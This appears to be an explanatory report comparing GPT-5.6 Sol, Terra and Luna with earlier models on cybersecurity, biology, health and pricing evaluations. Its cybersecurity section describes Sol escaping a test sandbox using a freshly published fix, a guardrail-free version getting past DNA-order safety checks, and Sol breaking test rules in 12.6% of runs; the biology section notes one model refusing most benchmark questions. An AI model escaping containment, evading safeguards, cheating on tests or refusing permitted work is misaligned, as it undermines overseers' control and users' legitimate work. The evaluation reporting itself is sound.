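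OpenAI listed no ExploitGym scores for Anthropic's models, but Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison, in which Sol scores higher than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview solved 157 of 898 challenges (17.5%) in two hours. It can't have solved more than 239 (26.6%) in six hours, because all the models in the study combined solved only that many, even counting the longer runs. OpenAI used a faster version of its service than the public one, so Sol could do more work in the same time. But GPT-5.5 scored only slightly higher in OpenAI's two-hour test than in Wang and colleagues' (15.1% against 13.4%), so the difference in set-up probably doesn't explain all of Sol's lead.

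Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences for their main runs. When they switched them back on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. OpenAI doesn't say in its description of its own runs whether the defences were on, so its results don't mean that Sol could break into a third of properly protected systems.

OpenAI also ran its cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, so the scores measure what the model can do rather than what an ordinary user could get it to do. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit when OpenAI's default filters were on.

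### SEC-Bench Pro and capture the flag

SEC-Bench Pro tests an earlier stage, finding the flaw. OpenAI used the May version, which has 183 known vulnerabilities in V8 and SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. The agent gets an old copy of the source code, the location of the relevant files and the general type of flaw. It has to write an input that triggers the flaw, without seeing the fix or the original report.

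*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs each submission on three versions of the software: the vulnerable one, one with the fix, and the latest. A language model then uses the results to judge whether the agent found the right flaw. In the paper's checks, 99.1% of the submissions the model accepted were correct, and it accepted 97.2% of the correct ones.

Sol solved 71.2% of the tasks, against 45.8% for GPT-5.5, and ultra mode added about three points. Sol's improvement could be anywhere from 8 to 25 points, because reports of GPT-5.5's score vary. According to Neowin, OpenAI reported a score of 63.1% for GPT-5.5 in June, while Lee and colleagues measured 58% on a newer version of the benchmark with 344 tasks, including some in Linux. All of the flaws were public, so descriptions of some may also have been in a model's training data.

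OpenAI's internal capture-the-flag set consists of 63 security puzzles in which the model must find a hidden flag. Sol scored 96.7%, the equivalent of missing about two puzzles. OpenAI had chosen puzzles that an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved, but Sol solved so many that even a far more capable model could beat it by only 3.3 points. The puzzles are also publicly available, so some solutions could have been in the training data.

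The result does support the High rating, which is what OpenAI used it for. In CVE-Bench, another test for that rating, the agent attacks web applications without seeing their source code. OpenAI found the GPT-5.6 models only slightly better at this than earlier models.

### Irregular's tests

Irregular, the security firm that tested Sol for OpenAI, describes it in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* as "slightly stronger than GPT-5.5", a more modest conclusion than the benchmark scores might suggest. OpenAI's system card describes Sol as "on-par or slightly stronger".

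FrontierCyber, the hardest of Irregular's three test suites, uses current commercial software and hardware with their normal defences on. Nobody has planted a flaw or told the model where to look. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (9.6%), and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205 (5.4%). Neither solved any in the most difficult group. The 4.3-point difference is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

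Each success was still serious, because the model had compromised a product people use. In a popular open-source database, Sol found a way for someone with a read-only account to run commands on the server. Irregular estimated that this would take an experienced professional several days. Sol also found a flaw in several current phone models that let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files. Irregular reported the flaws to those responsible for the products. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe ones, so Irregular didn't consider them a sign of a new level of ability.

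CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out an attack with many stages. Sol solved seven of the 11 scenarios at least once, including one that GPT-5.5 had not solved. Its average success rate was 28%, about three points higher than GPT-5.5's.

Irregular's Atomic Challenges each have a single objective. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both solved all 22 at least once, and their average success rates were within two percentage points of each other in all three categories. Even in avoiding detection, where there was plenty of room for improvement, Sol averaged only 56%, compared with 54% for GPT-5.5.

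Irregular didn't find Sol more economical either. Its average cost per success was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

### The UK government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Sol before its public release and found a clearer improvement. The results weren't in the June system card, but OpenAI added a summary in July.

Sol scored 95% on AISI's expert-level tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 85%. Both figures have a margin of error of about 10 points, so they are weak evidence of a difference. A simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, separated the models more. It has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

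Sol completed the attack in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had completed three of ten attempts in the spring. Ten attempts are too few for a firm ranking, but these results don't suggest that Sol was behind Mythos Preview.

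Sol never finished another simulation, Doing Life, which has extra protection such as antivirus software on every computer. It reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so once.

AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access and someone had told it to attack. AISI cautioned that its simulated networks were smaller and simpler than real ones and had no human defenders.

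Cheating probably doesn't explain Sol's lead over GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, AISI found that Sol broke the rules in 12.6% of cybersecurity test runs and GPT-5.5 did so in 11.4%.

### Why the results differ

Irregular's and OpenAI's findings are more similar than their wording suggests. Sol's success rate was about 1.8 times GPT-5.5's on FrontierCyber, and 1.65 times on ExploitGym when both models had equal time. The FrontierCyber gain looks small because both models failed more than 90% of the challenges, and Irregular recorded too few successes to be sure the gain was real. In two of the three Atomic Challenges categories, both models scored above 90%, which left little room to show a difference.

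That doesn't explain why Sol barely improved on CyScenarioBench, where it had plenty of room to improve. A likely reason is that Irregular's tests leave more decisions to the model. ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the agent a known flaw, and SEC-Bench Pro points it to the right files. Irregular found that Sol did worse when a task required quick decisions or consistent reasoning over a long period. Sol may have become much better at the technical work on a particular flaw, but not much better at organising an attack.

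AISI's network simulation doesn't fit this explanation well, because completing 32 steps also takes organisation. But the simulation covered only one network, whereas CyScenarioBench has 11 scenarios, so AISI's result may depend more on the particular steps involved.

Irregular also used its own harness, while OpenAI could choose settings that suited its models. As with Terminal-Bench, this difference could change the scores considerably.

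### High but not Critical

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has High cybersecurity capability if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. A model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of security flaws that matter in practice.

A model is Critical if it can, without human help, build working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

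OpenAI based its decision against a Critical rating mainly on an internal test called VulnLMP. In campaigns lasting several days, Sol searched for unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers. It could pursue many lines of investigation at once and use large amounts of computing power. OpenAI treated a crash only as a lead and required reproducible proof before counting a flaw as a security problem.

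Sol found credible flaws and turned some of them into building blocks for an exploit. In one case it gained some control through a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program. But it never produced a complete working exploit, even though people supervised and redirected the campaigns. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was judgement, especially about which leads deserved more work.

This is good evidence that Sol fell short of Critical, but it isn't conclusive. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests give a lower bound on Sol's ability, and that longer runs or better tools might reveal more. The system card also doesn't include the number of projects Sol attacked or the number of attempts it had.

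The decision also depends on how one reads "many" and "hardened" in OpenAI's definition. Irregular had seen Sol compromise real products with their defences on, through previously unknown flaws. But it succeeded less than 10% of the time, which is far short of doing so reliably across many critical systems.

### Defenders and attackers

OpenAI argued that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. If so, it should help defenders more than attackers, because a defender benefits from learning about a single flaw, while an attacker has to get every step right. Mowshowitz largely agreed, and thought releasing Sol quickly would probably make the world safer if OpenAI's safeguards could distinguish defence from attack.

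The tests support only part of OpenAI's argument. Sol found flaws in browsers that it couldn't fully exploit, but none of the cybersecurity tests in the system card measured how well it fixes them. Wang and colleagues also warn that skilled attackers could finish an exploit that a model left incomplete.

Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw to attackers, as one of Irregular's cases shows. Sol had to escape from a sandbox, and noticed that the software's developers had added a fix to their public code 55 minutes before the test began. It identified the flaw from the fix and used it to escape within five hours of the fix appearing. The developers released the corrected version four days later, so an attacker with the same ability would have had most of that time to use the flaw against ordinary users.

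### How far Sol was from Mythos

Mowshowitz guessed that Sol was better than GPT-5.5 at cybersecurity but only "roughly a third of the way to Mythos". He argued that GPT-5.5 and Sol could already do any individual step that Mythos could, and that Mythos stood out because it could complete a whole attack. He thought Mythos would qualify as Critical under OpenAI's definition, though he acknowledged a lot of uncertainty.

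A third looks too low if the comparison is with Mythos Preview. Sol nearly equalled it on ExploitBench and did better on ExploitGym and in AISI's network simulation, although differences in set-up limit the comparison. AISI had not yet published its results when Mowshowitz wrote.

Mowshowitz's estimate is harder to judge for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, Sol closed 85% of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5, but that score includes a lot of credit for intermediate steps, and his argument is about complete attacks. The number of ExploitBench flaws on which each model achieved code execution would be a much better test, but OpenAI published only the averages.

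## How capable was GPT-5.6 Sol in biology and health?

Sol was much better than GPT-5.5 at long genomics analyses, though it still failed more than two thirds of them. It also gave better answers to clinicians' questions, and SecureBio, an outside tester, found gains in specialist knowledge. But Sol did no better than GPT-5.5 on some tests of laboratory troubleshooting and protein prediction. OpenAI rated Sol's biological capability High but not Critical.

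### GeneBench v1

GeneBench v1, the only biology benchmark in the June announcement, tests whether an agent can draw correct conclusions from messy data. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) describes 103 problems, mostly in genetics, and estimates that a typical one would take an expert 10 to 40 hours. Li and Ho both worked at OpenAI, so the company was reporting results on its own test.

One problem concerns LDL cholesterol, a common measure of heart risk. The agent gets data on 520 people invited to a study. It must find which of 60 genetic variants has the strongest link to cholesterol, how large the effect is, and what the group's average level would be without treatment. Three things make the obvious analysis wrong:

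- Some people take statins, which lower their measured cholesterol. Earlier, untreated measurements for 100 people let the agent estimate what the others' levels would be without the drug.
- People with high cholesterol were more likely to come for the blood test. The agent has to correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of people who seldom came. If a quarter of one kind attended, each of them should count as four people.
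- Two of the variants have faulty data, and the agent has to drop them.

The instructions mention none of this. GPT-5.5 solved the problem in 42.4% of its attempts.

Li and Ho simulated the data so that each problem would have one defensible answer and plausible mistakes would lead to clearly different ones. But simulated data lack some of the gaps and oddities of real studies. An attempt passes only if every requested figure is correct, and a model's score is its average pass rate over all problems.

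This all-or-nothing scoring keeps scores low. Each problem has 3 to 13 points at which a wrong choice spoils the result, with a median of six. If an agent made each of six choices correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass 0.8⁶, or 26%, of its attempts. Raising its accuracy on each choice from 78% to 82% would lift the pass rate from about 22% to 30%.

Those are the scores in OpenAI's June chart. The Decoder reported best results of 30% for Sol and 22% for GPT-5.5, with Sol using fewer tokens. But Li and Ho had reported 25.0% for GPT-5.5 at xhigh, its highest reasoning effort, and 22.2% one level lower. OpenAI may have rerun the test or left out the top level. Sol's gain was therefore eight points if GPT-5.5's best score was 22%, or five if it was 25%.

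GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of the older model meant for the hardest questions, had scored 33.2% on the same benchmark, higher than Sol's 30%, though in a separate harness.

### GeneBench-Pro

OpenAI's July results come from a different benchmark with a similar name. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) dropped three of the original problems because of fatal flaws, substantially redesigned 54 and added 29, for a total of 129. Sol scored 28.7% on the new version and GPT-5.5 scored 12.0%. Sol's June score of 30% isn't directly comparable with its July score because the problems had changed.

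Eleven outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems. One reviewer found that a reference solution didn't properly carry out its intended statistical method, so a correct analysis could have failed. Li and Ho fixed the problem. Version 1 did not have this outside review, which is another reason to trust the July scores more.

The July gap is also much wider. The 95% intervals are 22.5% to 35.1% for Sol and 8.2% to 16.1% for GPT-5.5, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Sol scored higher both on the problems that outsiders had reviewed (25.7% against 9.3%) and on the rest (34.1% against 16.6%).

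It is less clear why GPT-5.5's score fell by roughly half while Sol's hardly changed. Harder problems may separate the two models better. But OpenAI used its own leading models to test problems and make them harder (*Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, 2026). If GPT-5.5 was one of those models, the process may have favoured problems that GPT-5.5 in particular got wrong, which would exaggerate Sol's lead. Scores on just the 46 problems that Li and Ho had not redesigned would help settle this, but they didn't publish any.

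Sol's efficiency is easier to establish:

| Model and reasoning effort | Pass rate | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 12.0% | 28,700 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 14.4% | 5,600 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 22.5% | 14,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 28.7% | 33,200 |

At low effort, Sol matched GPT-5.5's best result with about a fifth of the tokens. But Sol's best result took slightly more tokens than GPT-5.5's best.

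Li and Ho found that weaker models usually notice a problem in the data but don't change their analysis enough to deal with it. In one task, the agent had to estimate how a gene affected the amount of a protein, using measurements of six of the protein's fragments. Two fragments gave results that conflicted with the other four. GPT-5.5 averaged all six, while Sol left out those two and got the right answer. Lex Flagel, a data scientist who reviewed some of the problems, still thought that most agents weren't cautious enough about faulty data.

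Sol's reliability also varied greatly from problem to problem. It solved 30.2% of the problems in at least half of its attempts, but never solved 45.7%. OpenAI compares a computing cost of several dollars per problem with 20 to 40 hours of an expert's time, worth thousands of dollars. This overstates the savings, because a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one and an expert would have to spend time checking it.

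Claude Opus 4.8 came closest among other companies' models, with 16.0%. OpenAI left out Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because that model refuses most of the questions, so Sol's lead over Anthropic on this benchmark partly reflects what each company allows its models to answer.

Sol outscored GPT-5.5 on two other tests in OpenAI's July table, as it did on GeneBench-Pro. It scored 59.9% against 50.4% on LifeSciBench, which covers expert-level work in the life sciences, and 48.3% against 35.5% on MedChemBench, an internal chemistry test. Together, the three results support OpenAI's claim of broad improvements in biology much better than the June chart did, but OpenAI created all three tests.

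### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio provided the main outside evidence. It tested two versions of Sol, and OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for both. OpenAI said the first version was representative of the launch model. The second, a "railfree" version, also lacked the trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the models, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

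SecureBio has four tests of biological knowledge. The best scores from any version of Sol were:

- World-Class Bio: 68.3%, against 59.7% for GPT-5.5
- Human Pathogen Capabilities Test: 68.4%
- Molecular Biology Capabilities Test: 60.0%
- Virology Capabilities Test: 53.5%

The largest gain over GPT-5.5 was on World-Class Bio, a set of open-ended questions about subjects that only a handful of specialists know well. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* attributes the 68.3% score to the version without guardrails, but SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about the same score for the launch version. Removing the refusals therefore made little difference to this result. The launch version also set records on the virology and molecular biology tests, but not on the pathogen test.

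A score of 53.5% in virology is higher than it looks. OpenAI ran a similar test with SecureBio's questions, in which the model reads about a laboratory problem and must pick every true statement from a list of four to ten. Any wrong or missing choice means no credit, so a random guess would succeed about one time in 15 with four statements, and less often with more. Virologists averaged 22.1%, while Sol scored 55.5% in OpenAI's run, close to SecureBio's result.

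Models had beaten experts on such questions before. According to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the much older GPT-4o had matched the median virologist on SecureBio's test.

The gains were smaller when Sol had to carry out a task as an agent. In ReproBAIT, an agent reads a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and tries to rebuild the tool. The railfree version recovered 85% of the original tools' performance, while the launch version recovered 82%, the same as GPT-5.5. On a protein-design test, the launch version did best on every task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning.

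The railfree version also set a record on a test of whether an agent can get past companies' safety checks on DNA orders. It used a known method that SecureBio considered inconvenient in practice. The launch version refused the task, so the record reflects the underlying model's ability rather than what customers could get from it.

SecureBio's biologists also questioned the railfree version. They found that it was useful even to experts, particularly laboratory scientists with little computing experience, but still needed human help because its judgement was weak.

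SecureBio also tested Sol's safeguards after the preview began. Sol properly answered 99% of harmless questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. This is a significant weakness in a model with so much specialist knowledge.

### Laboratory tests and expert thresholds

OpenAI ran seven biological tests of its own to decide Sol's risk rating. Each has a threshold, a score above which OpenAI considers the result a sign of dangerous capability. The first four tests in this table concern the High rating and the last three concern Critical:

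| Test | Sol's result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.5% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 43.5% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | no higher than 84.1% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.0% | 36.4% |
| Protein-packaging prediction | 0.529 | 0.600 |
| Protein-binding prediction | below threshold | 30% |
| DNA sequence design | below threshold | 90% |

For three of the High tests, OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th percentile of experts' scores, which only a fifth of the experts beat. It took the virology figure from SecureBio, which had tested 36 virologists, and tested experts itself for ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. The standard is demanding, but the groups were small. Nineteen scientists took ProtocolQA and 12 took TroubleshootingBench, so two or three people largely determined the TroubleshootingBench threshold. For the tacit-knowledge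 test, the threshold is the experts' consensus score, found by marking the most common expert answer to each question.

ProtocolQA has 108 questions about correcting errors in well-known published laboratory procedures. Sol answered about 47 correctly and would have needed about 58 to reach the threshold. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about unpublished procedures, and Sol comfortably beat the threshold. Sol's scores on the two tests were similar, so it passed one and failed the other mainly because the experts found the unpublished procedures harder.

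Sol scored below GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI suggested that the test might be saturated, meaning that the best models already score about as high as they can and remaining differences are mostly noise. Saturation would be odd at a score of 48%, unless many of the questions are faulty or have disputed answers. Noise alone is a more plausible explanation. The standard error for 156 questions is about four points, so a small decline would mean little, but the result doesn't show improvement either.

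The tacit-knowledge test has only 60 questions, which cover practical details that people usually learn by doing the work. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the models. Even then, the best GPT-5.6 model on the test, Terra, scored 84.1%, below GPT-5.5.

Sol scored 0.529 on a protein packaging test, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 0.528. In the test, the model predicts how well 1,000 variants of the outer shell of AAV will package. AAV is a virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapies. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the variants in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. A simple method based on an open protein model scores 0.288, well below both OpenAI models.

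### The biological risk rating

In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. All three GPT-5.6 models received that rating because they passed three of the four thresholds. OpenAI called the rating a precaution and acknowledged that two of those tests might be saturated. It also said that further studies of how much a model helps people in a real laboratory could change the conclusion. Caution makes sense because a model can answer questions about laboratory work without being able to make a novice competent at it.

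A model rated Critical could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI ruled out a Critical rating because the models passed none of the three design thresholds. SecureBio found that Sol still needed human judgement, which supports the decision.

The three tests are limited evidence because they stand in for a much larger process and because OpenAI set their thresholds partly by surveying experts and partly by its own judgement. As in cybersecurity, OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

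### HealthBench

HealthBench tests answers to health questions against a list of criteria, and HealthBench Professional does the same for questions that clinicians might ask. Longer answers can meet more criteria without being more useful, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. For HealthBench Professional, the formula is

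adjusted score = original score − 1.47 × (length − 2,000) / 500.

Sol's answers averaged 3,228 characters, which cost it 3.6 points. GPT-5.5's averaged 3,818 and lost it about 5.4. The other versions use different penalties:

| Test | Sol, adjusted | GPT-5.5, adjusted | Sol, original | GPT-5.5, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 56.5 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
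| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 33.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.5 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 95.7 |

Sol's gain over GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional is convincing, since it scored 6.9 points higher even before the adjustment. The exact size of the gain is uncertain. OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at 49.5 in its July launch post, which would make the gain 11 points, but the system card published the same day still had 51.8, which would make it 8.7. OpenAI didn't explain the difference in the launch post.

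Sol's half-point lead on the older HealthBench and its small lead on HealthBench Hard come entirely from its shorter answers. Those answers met fewer of the criteria, though a user who values brevity may still prefer them. GPT-5, released in 2025, had higher adjusted scores than Sol on both tests, with 57.7 on HealthBench and 34.7 on HealthBench Hard.

OpenAI believes that the best models are approaching the highest score that HealthBench can reliably measure. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, because gains on that benchmark have better predicted gains on its other internal health tests. That is a reasonable way to choose a benchmark, but outsiders can't verify the pattern without the internal results.

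## What were Sol, Terra and Luna each meant for, and did their results fit their prices?

OpenAI meant Sol for the hardest work, Terra for everyday work at half Sol's price, and Luna for large volumes of simpler work at a fifth of Sol's price. The July results mostly fit that plan. Terra outscored GPT-5.5 on about three quarters of OpenAI's tests at half the price, and Luna was not far behind GPT-5.5 on many of them. But the gaps between the three models varied widely. Luna did almost as well as Sol on some professional work, but scored less than half as high on exploiting software flaws and searching very long texts.

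### Three models and a new naming system

In June, OpenAI called Sol its flagship, Terra "a balanced model for everyday work" and Luna "a fast and affordable model". In OpenAI's developer documentation, *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes that model as suited to complex professional work, and *GPT-5.6 Luna* recommends Luna for high-volume jobs where cost matters. Tencent Technology, a Chinese news outlet, gave examples in its report on the preview: long coding projects for Sol, customer support and document analysis for Terra, and summaries and drafts for Luna.

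OpenAI also suggested using the models together. Its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) gives the example of a coding job in which Sol settles the open questions and writes the plan, and Luna then makes the changes and runs the tests. A developer has to set this up, because a request for plain "gpt-5.6" goes to Sol, the most expensive of the three.

The number in each name is the generation, and OpenAI calls Sol, Terra and Luna "durable capability tiers that can advance on their own cadence". OpenAI could therefore release a new Luna without releasing a new Sol. According to gihyo.jp, Altman said the names refer to the sun, the earth and the moon, as a metaphor for the models' relative sizes. OpenAI has not published the actual sizes.

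In earlier GPT-5 models, the flagship had no suffix and the smaller versions were called "mini" and "nano". Tencent Technology, citing VentureBeat's unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI wanted to drop those two labels.

According to the launch-day wording of OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *GPT 5.6 release* (ndurner, 2026), Sol roughly corresponds to the older models without a suffix, Terra to mini and Luna to nano. Box (2026), a cloud-storage company that offers Terra to its customers, also compares Terra to mini. But OpenAI's Yu Bai said that Terra and Luna were closer to the flagship than the old mini and nano had been, and that it was hard to keep calling them mini models.

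### Prices at launch

Prices are one way to check the two descriptions. This table's last column gives the cost of a job with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, about what an agent might use to read part of a software project and write a substantial change.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $1.60 |
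| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $15.00 | $0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $1.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15.00 | $0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $4.50 | $0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | $1.25 | $0.065 |

For Sol, the input costs 0.2 × $5 = $1.00 and the output costs 0.02 × $30 = $0.60. Output makes up less than a tenth of the tokens but more than a third of the cost, so a model that reasons at length can be expensive even when its final answer is short.

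At the prices listed in TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano on APIs*, mini cost 30% as much as GPT-5.4, and nano about 8%. At launch, Terra cost 50% as much as Sol, and Luna 20%. OpenAI therefore priced the smaller models much closer to the flagship than before, which supports Bai. OpenAI's July results don't include mini or nano, so they can't show whether the gap in ability had narrowed by as much. The documentation is right about each model's place in the range, but a customer who moved from nano to Luna on launch day would have paid about five times as much.

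Luna was not OpenAI's cheapest model at first, since it cost more than GPT-5.4 mini. *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* (Moon, 2026) nevertheless described the family as including OpenAI's most affordable model yet.

Terra's price also looks less generous over a longer period. OpenAI compared Terra with GPT-5.5, but Apidog, a maker of software tools, pointed out that GPT-5.5 had doubled the price of GPT-5.4 in April. Terra cost the same as GPT-5.4, so only customers who had moved to GPT-5.5 could halve their price per token by switching. Those still using GPT-5.4 would get a newer model for the same price.

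### Caching and long prompts

Each time an agent calls the model for its next step, it may have to resend its instructions, the files it has read and a record of its earlier steps. Caching lets OpenAI reuse its processing of the repeated text and charge less for it.

With GPT-5.6, storing text in the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price. Developers can mark where the reusable part ends, and OpenAI keeps it for at least 30 minutes. If an agent sends the same text *n* times while it remains in the cache, the cost as a share of the normal price is

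(1.25 + 0.1 × (*n* − 1)) / *n*.

Sending 100,000 tokens to Sol ten times would cost $5.00 without caching. With caching, it costs about $1.08, made up of $0.625 to store the text and $0.05 for each of the nine later reads. Caching saves money from the first reuse, since two requests cost 67.5% of the normal price. But storing text that the agent never reuses costs 25% more than sending it uncached. The storage charge applies only to GPT-5.6 and later models, so the same tokens could cost different amounts on Sol and GPT-5.5, even though the two have the same list price.

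If a request's input exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole request. *Flagship models*, an OpenAI price list from after August's price cut, has Sol at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, rising to $8 and $30 for long requests. At those prices, a request with 270,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs $1.48, and adding 10,000 input tokens raises that to $2.84. An agent's cost per request could therefore nearly double in one step if its history grows past the limit.

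### How the three models compared

OpenAI published scores for all three models on 9 July. These six tests show how much the gaps varied:

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.8% | 87.4% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a mix of subjects) | 58.9 | 55 | 51.2 | 54.8 |
| Agents' Last Exam (long professional tasks) | 52.7% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 46.9% |
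| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 62.6% | 50.2% | 45.6% | 47.5% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting known flaws) | 73.5% | 52.9% | 33.2% | 47.9% |
| MRCR v2 (finding text in 256,000 to 512,000 tokens) | 91.5% | 89.6% | 41.3% | 81.5% |

Terra beat GPT-5.5 on all six. Its lead on the Intelligence Index, the broadest of them, was only 0.2 points, so "competitive" was a fair description. In the full July table, Terra scored lower than GPT-5.5 mostly on tests of mathematics, science questions and images. Its largest deficit was 4.2 points, on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. ndurner also noted that Terra and Luna made more factual errors than GPT-5.5, while Sol made fewer. For a business that answers customers' questions, those errors could matter more than a slightly higher index score.

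OpenAI reported Terminal-Bench scores for Sol and Terra that were only 1.4 points apart, a difference of little more than one task. Their scores were even closer on OpenAI's research debugging test, and Terra scored higher than Sol on two other research tests.

Terra and Luna were just as close on professional work. They were 0.1 points apart on Agents' Last Exam, which covers 55 fields, and almost level on GDPval-AA, another test of professional tasks. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Sol's rating was 1,747.8, Terra's 1,593 and Luna's 1,591.8. The predicted chance that Sol's work beats Terra's is

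1 / (1 + 10^(−154.8/400)) ≈ 0.71,

while Terra against Luna is almost exactly even. On this evidence, someone paying for professional work had a good reason to choose Sol over Terra but little reason to choose Terra over Luna.

Sol's advantage was largest on tasks that were difficult for all three models. It scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, while Terra scored 0.8% and Luna 0.18%. On ExploitBench, Sol was more than 20 points ahead of Terra and 40 ahead of Luna. Strong models now fail few Terminal-Bench tasks, which limits how far apart their scores can be. Difficulty can't fully explain the size of the gaps, though, because scores on Agents' Last Exam were also close together even though every model failed nearly half of it.

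### Luna and long documents

Luna can take in up to 922,000 tokens at once, enough for several long books, but it does not always use them well. In the version of MRCR that OpenAI ran, a long conversation contains eight very similar requests with their answers, and the model has to reproduce one particular answer, such as the third of eight poems on the same subject. Luna scored 41.3%, less than half of Terra's score.

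OpenAI gives Luna the same 41.3% for conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens. Sol, Terra and GPT-5.5 all scored 7 to 18 points lower on the longer conversations, so Luna's matching scores may be a coincidence or a copying error in the table. Either way, Luna's score at the shorter length is far below the other models' scores.

Luna did much better on GraphWalks, in which the model reads a long list of links between points and finds every point a given number of steps from the start. With 256,000 tokens, it scored 81.3%, ahead of Terra's 76.9%. With a million, Luna fell to 51.2% and Terra to 71.2%, both still above GPT-5.5's 45.4%. Luna therefore seems to struggle more with telling similar passages apart than with long inputs in general, and this gets worse at extreme lengths. It would be wise to test Luna carefully before relying on it to compare dozens of nearly identical contracts,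 but sorting thousands of short documents one at a time wouldn't expose this weakness.

### Price per token and cost per task

Luna's tokens cost a fifth as much as Sol's at launch, but a task could cost more than a fifth as much on Luna. A smaller model may use more tokens because it reasons for longer, takes more steps or has to correct its mistakes.

OpenAI's claims show this effect. For browsing and computer use, OpenAI estimated that Luna nearly matched GPT-5.5's best performance at less than half the cost. If Luna had used as many tokens as GPT-5.5, it would have cost a fifth as much. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI put both Terra and Luna at around one-sixteenth of the cost of Claude Fable 5. Luna was no cheaper than Terra on that test even though its tokens cost 40% as much, so it must have used about two and a half times as many.

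Roboflow, a company that makes computer-vision tools, found something similar when it tested Luna and Terra on visual reasoning at high effort. Luna scored 65.6% and Terra 65.3%, a tie given the margins of error. Luna cost $0.0015 per question and Terra $0.0067. But Luna took 12.3 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for Terra, even though OpenAI calls Luna its fastest model. If Roboflow used the prices in force after July, when Luna's tokens cost a tenth as much as Terra's, Luna must have used more than twice as many tokens, which would explain the longer wait.

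Failures also add to the cost. Suppose Sol succeeds at a certain kind of job 90% of the time and Luna 40%, and each attempt uses the tokens in the example above. The average cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, or $1.78 for Sol and $0.80 for Luna. Luna is cheaper if checking the attempts is free. If a person spends $5 worth of time checking each one, the cost per success is $7.33 for Sol and $13.30 for Luna. Cheap models are therefore best for jobs they rarely fail or that a program can check automatically. This calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is too optimistic for jobs a model always gets wrong.

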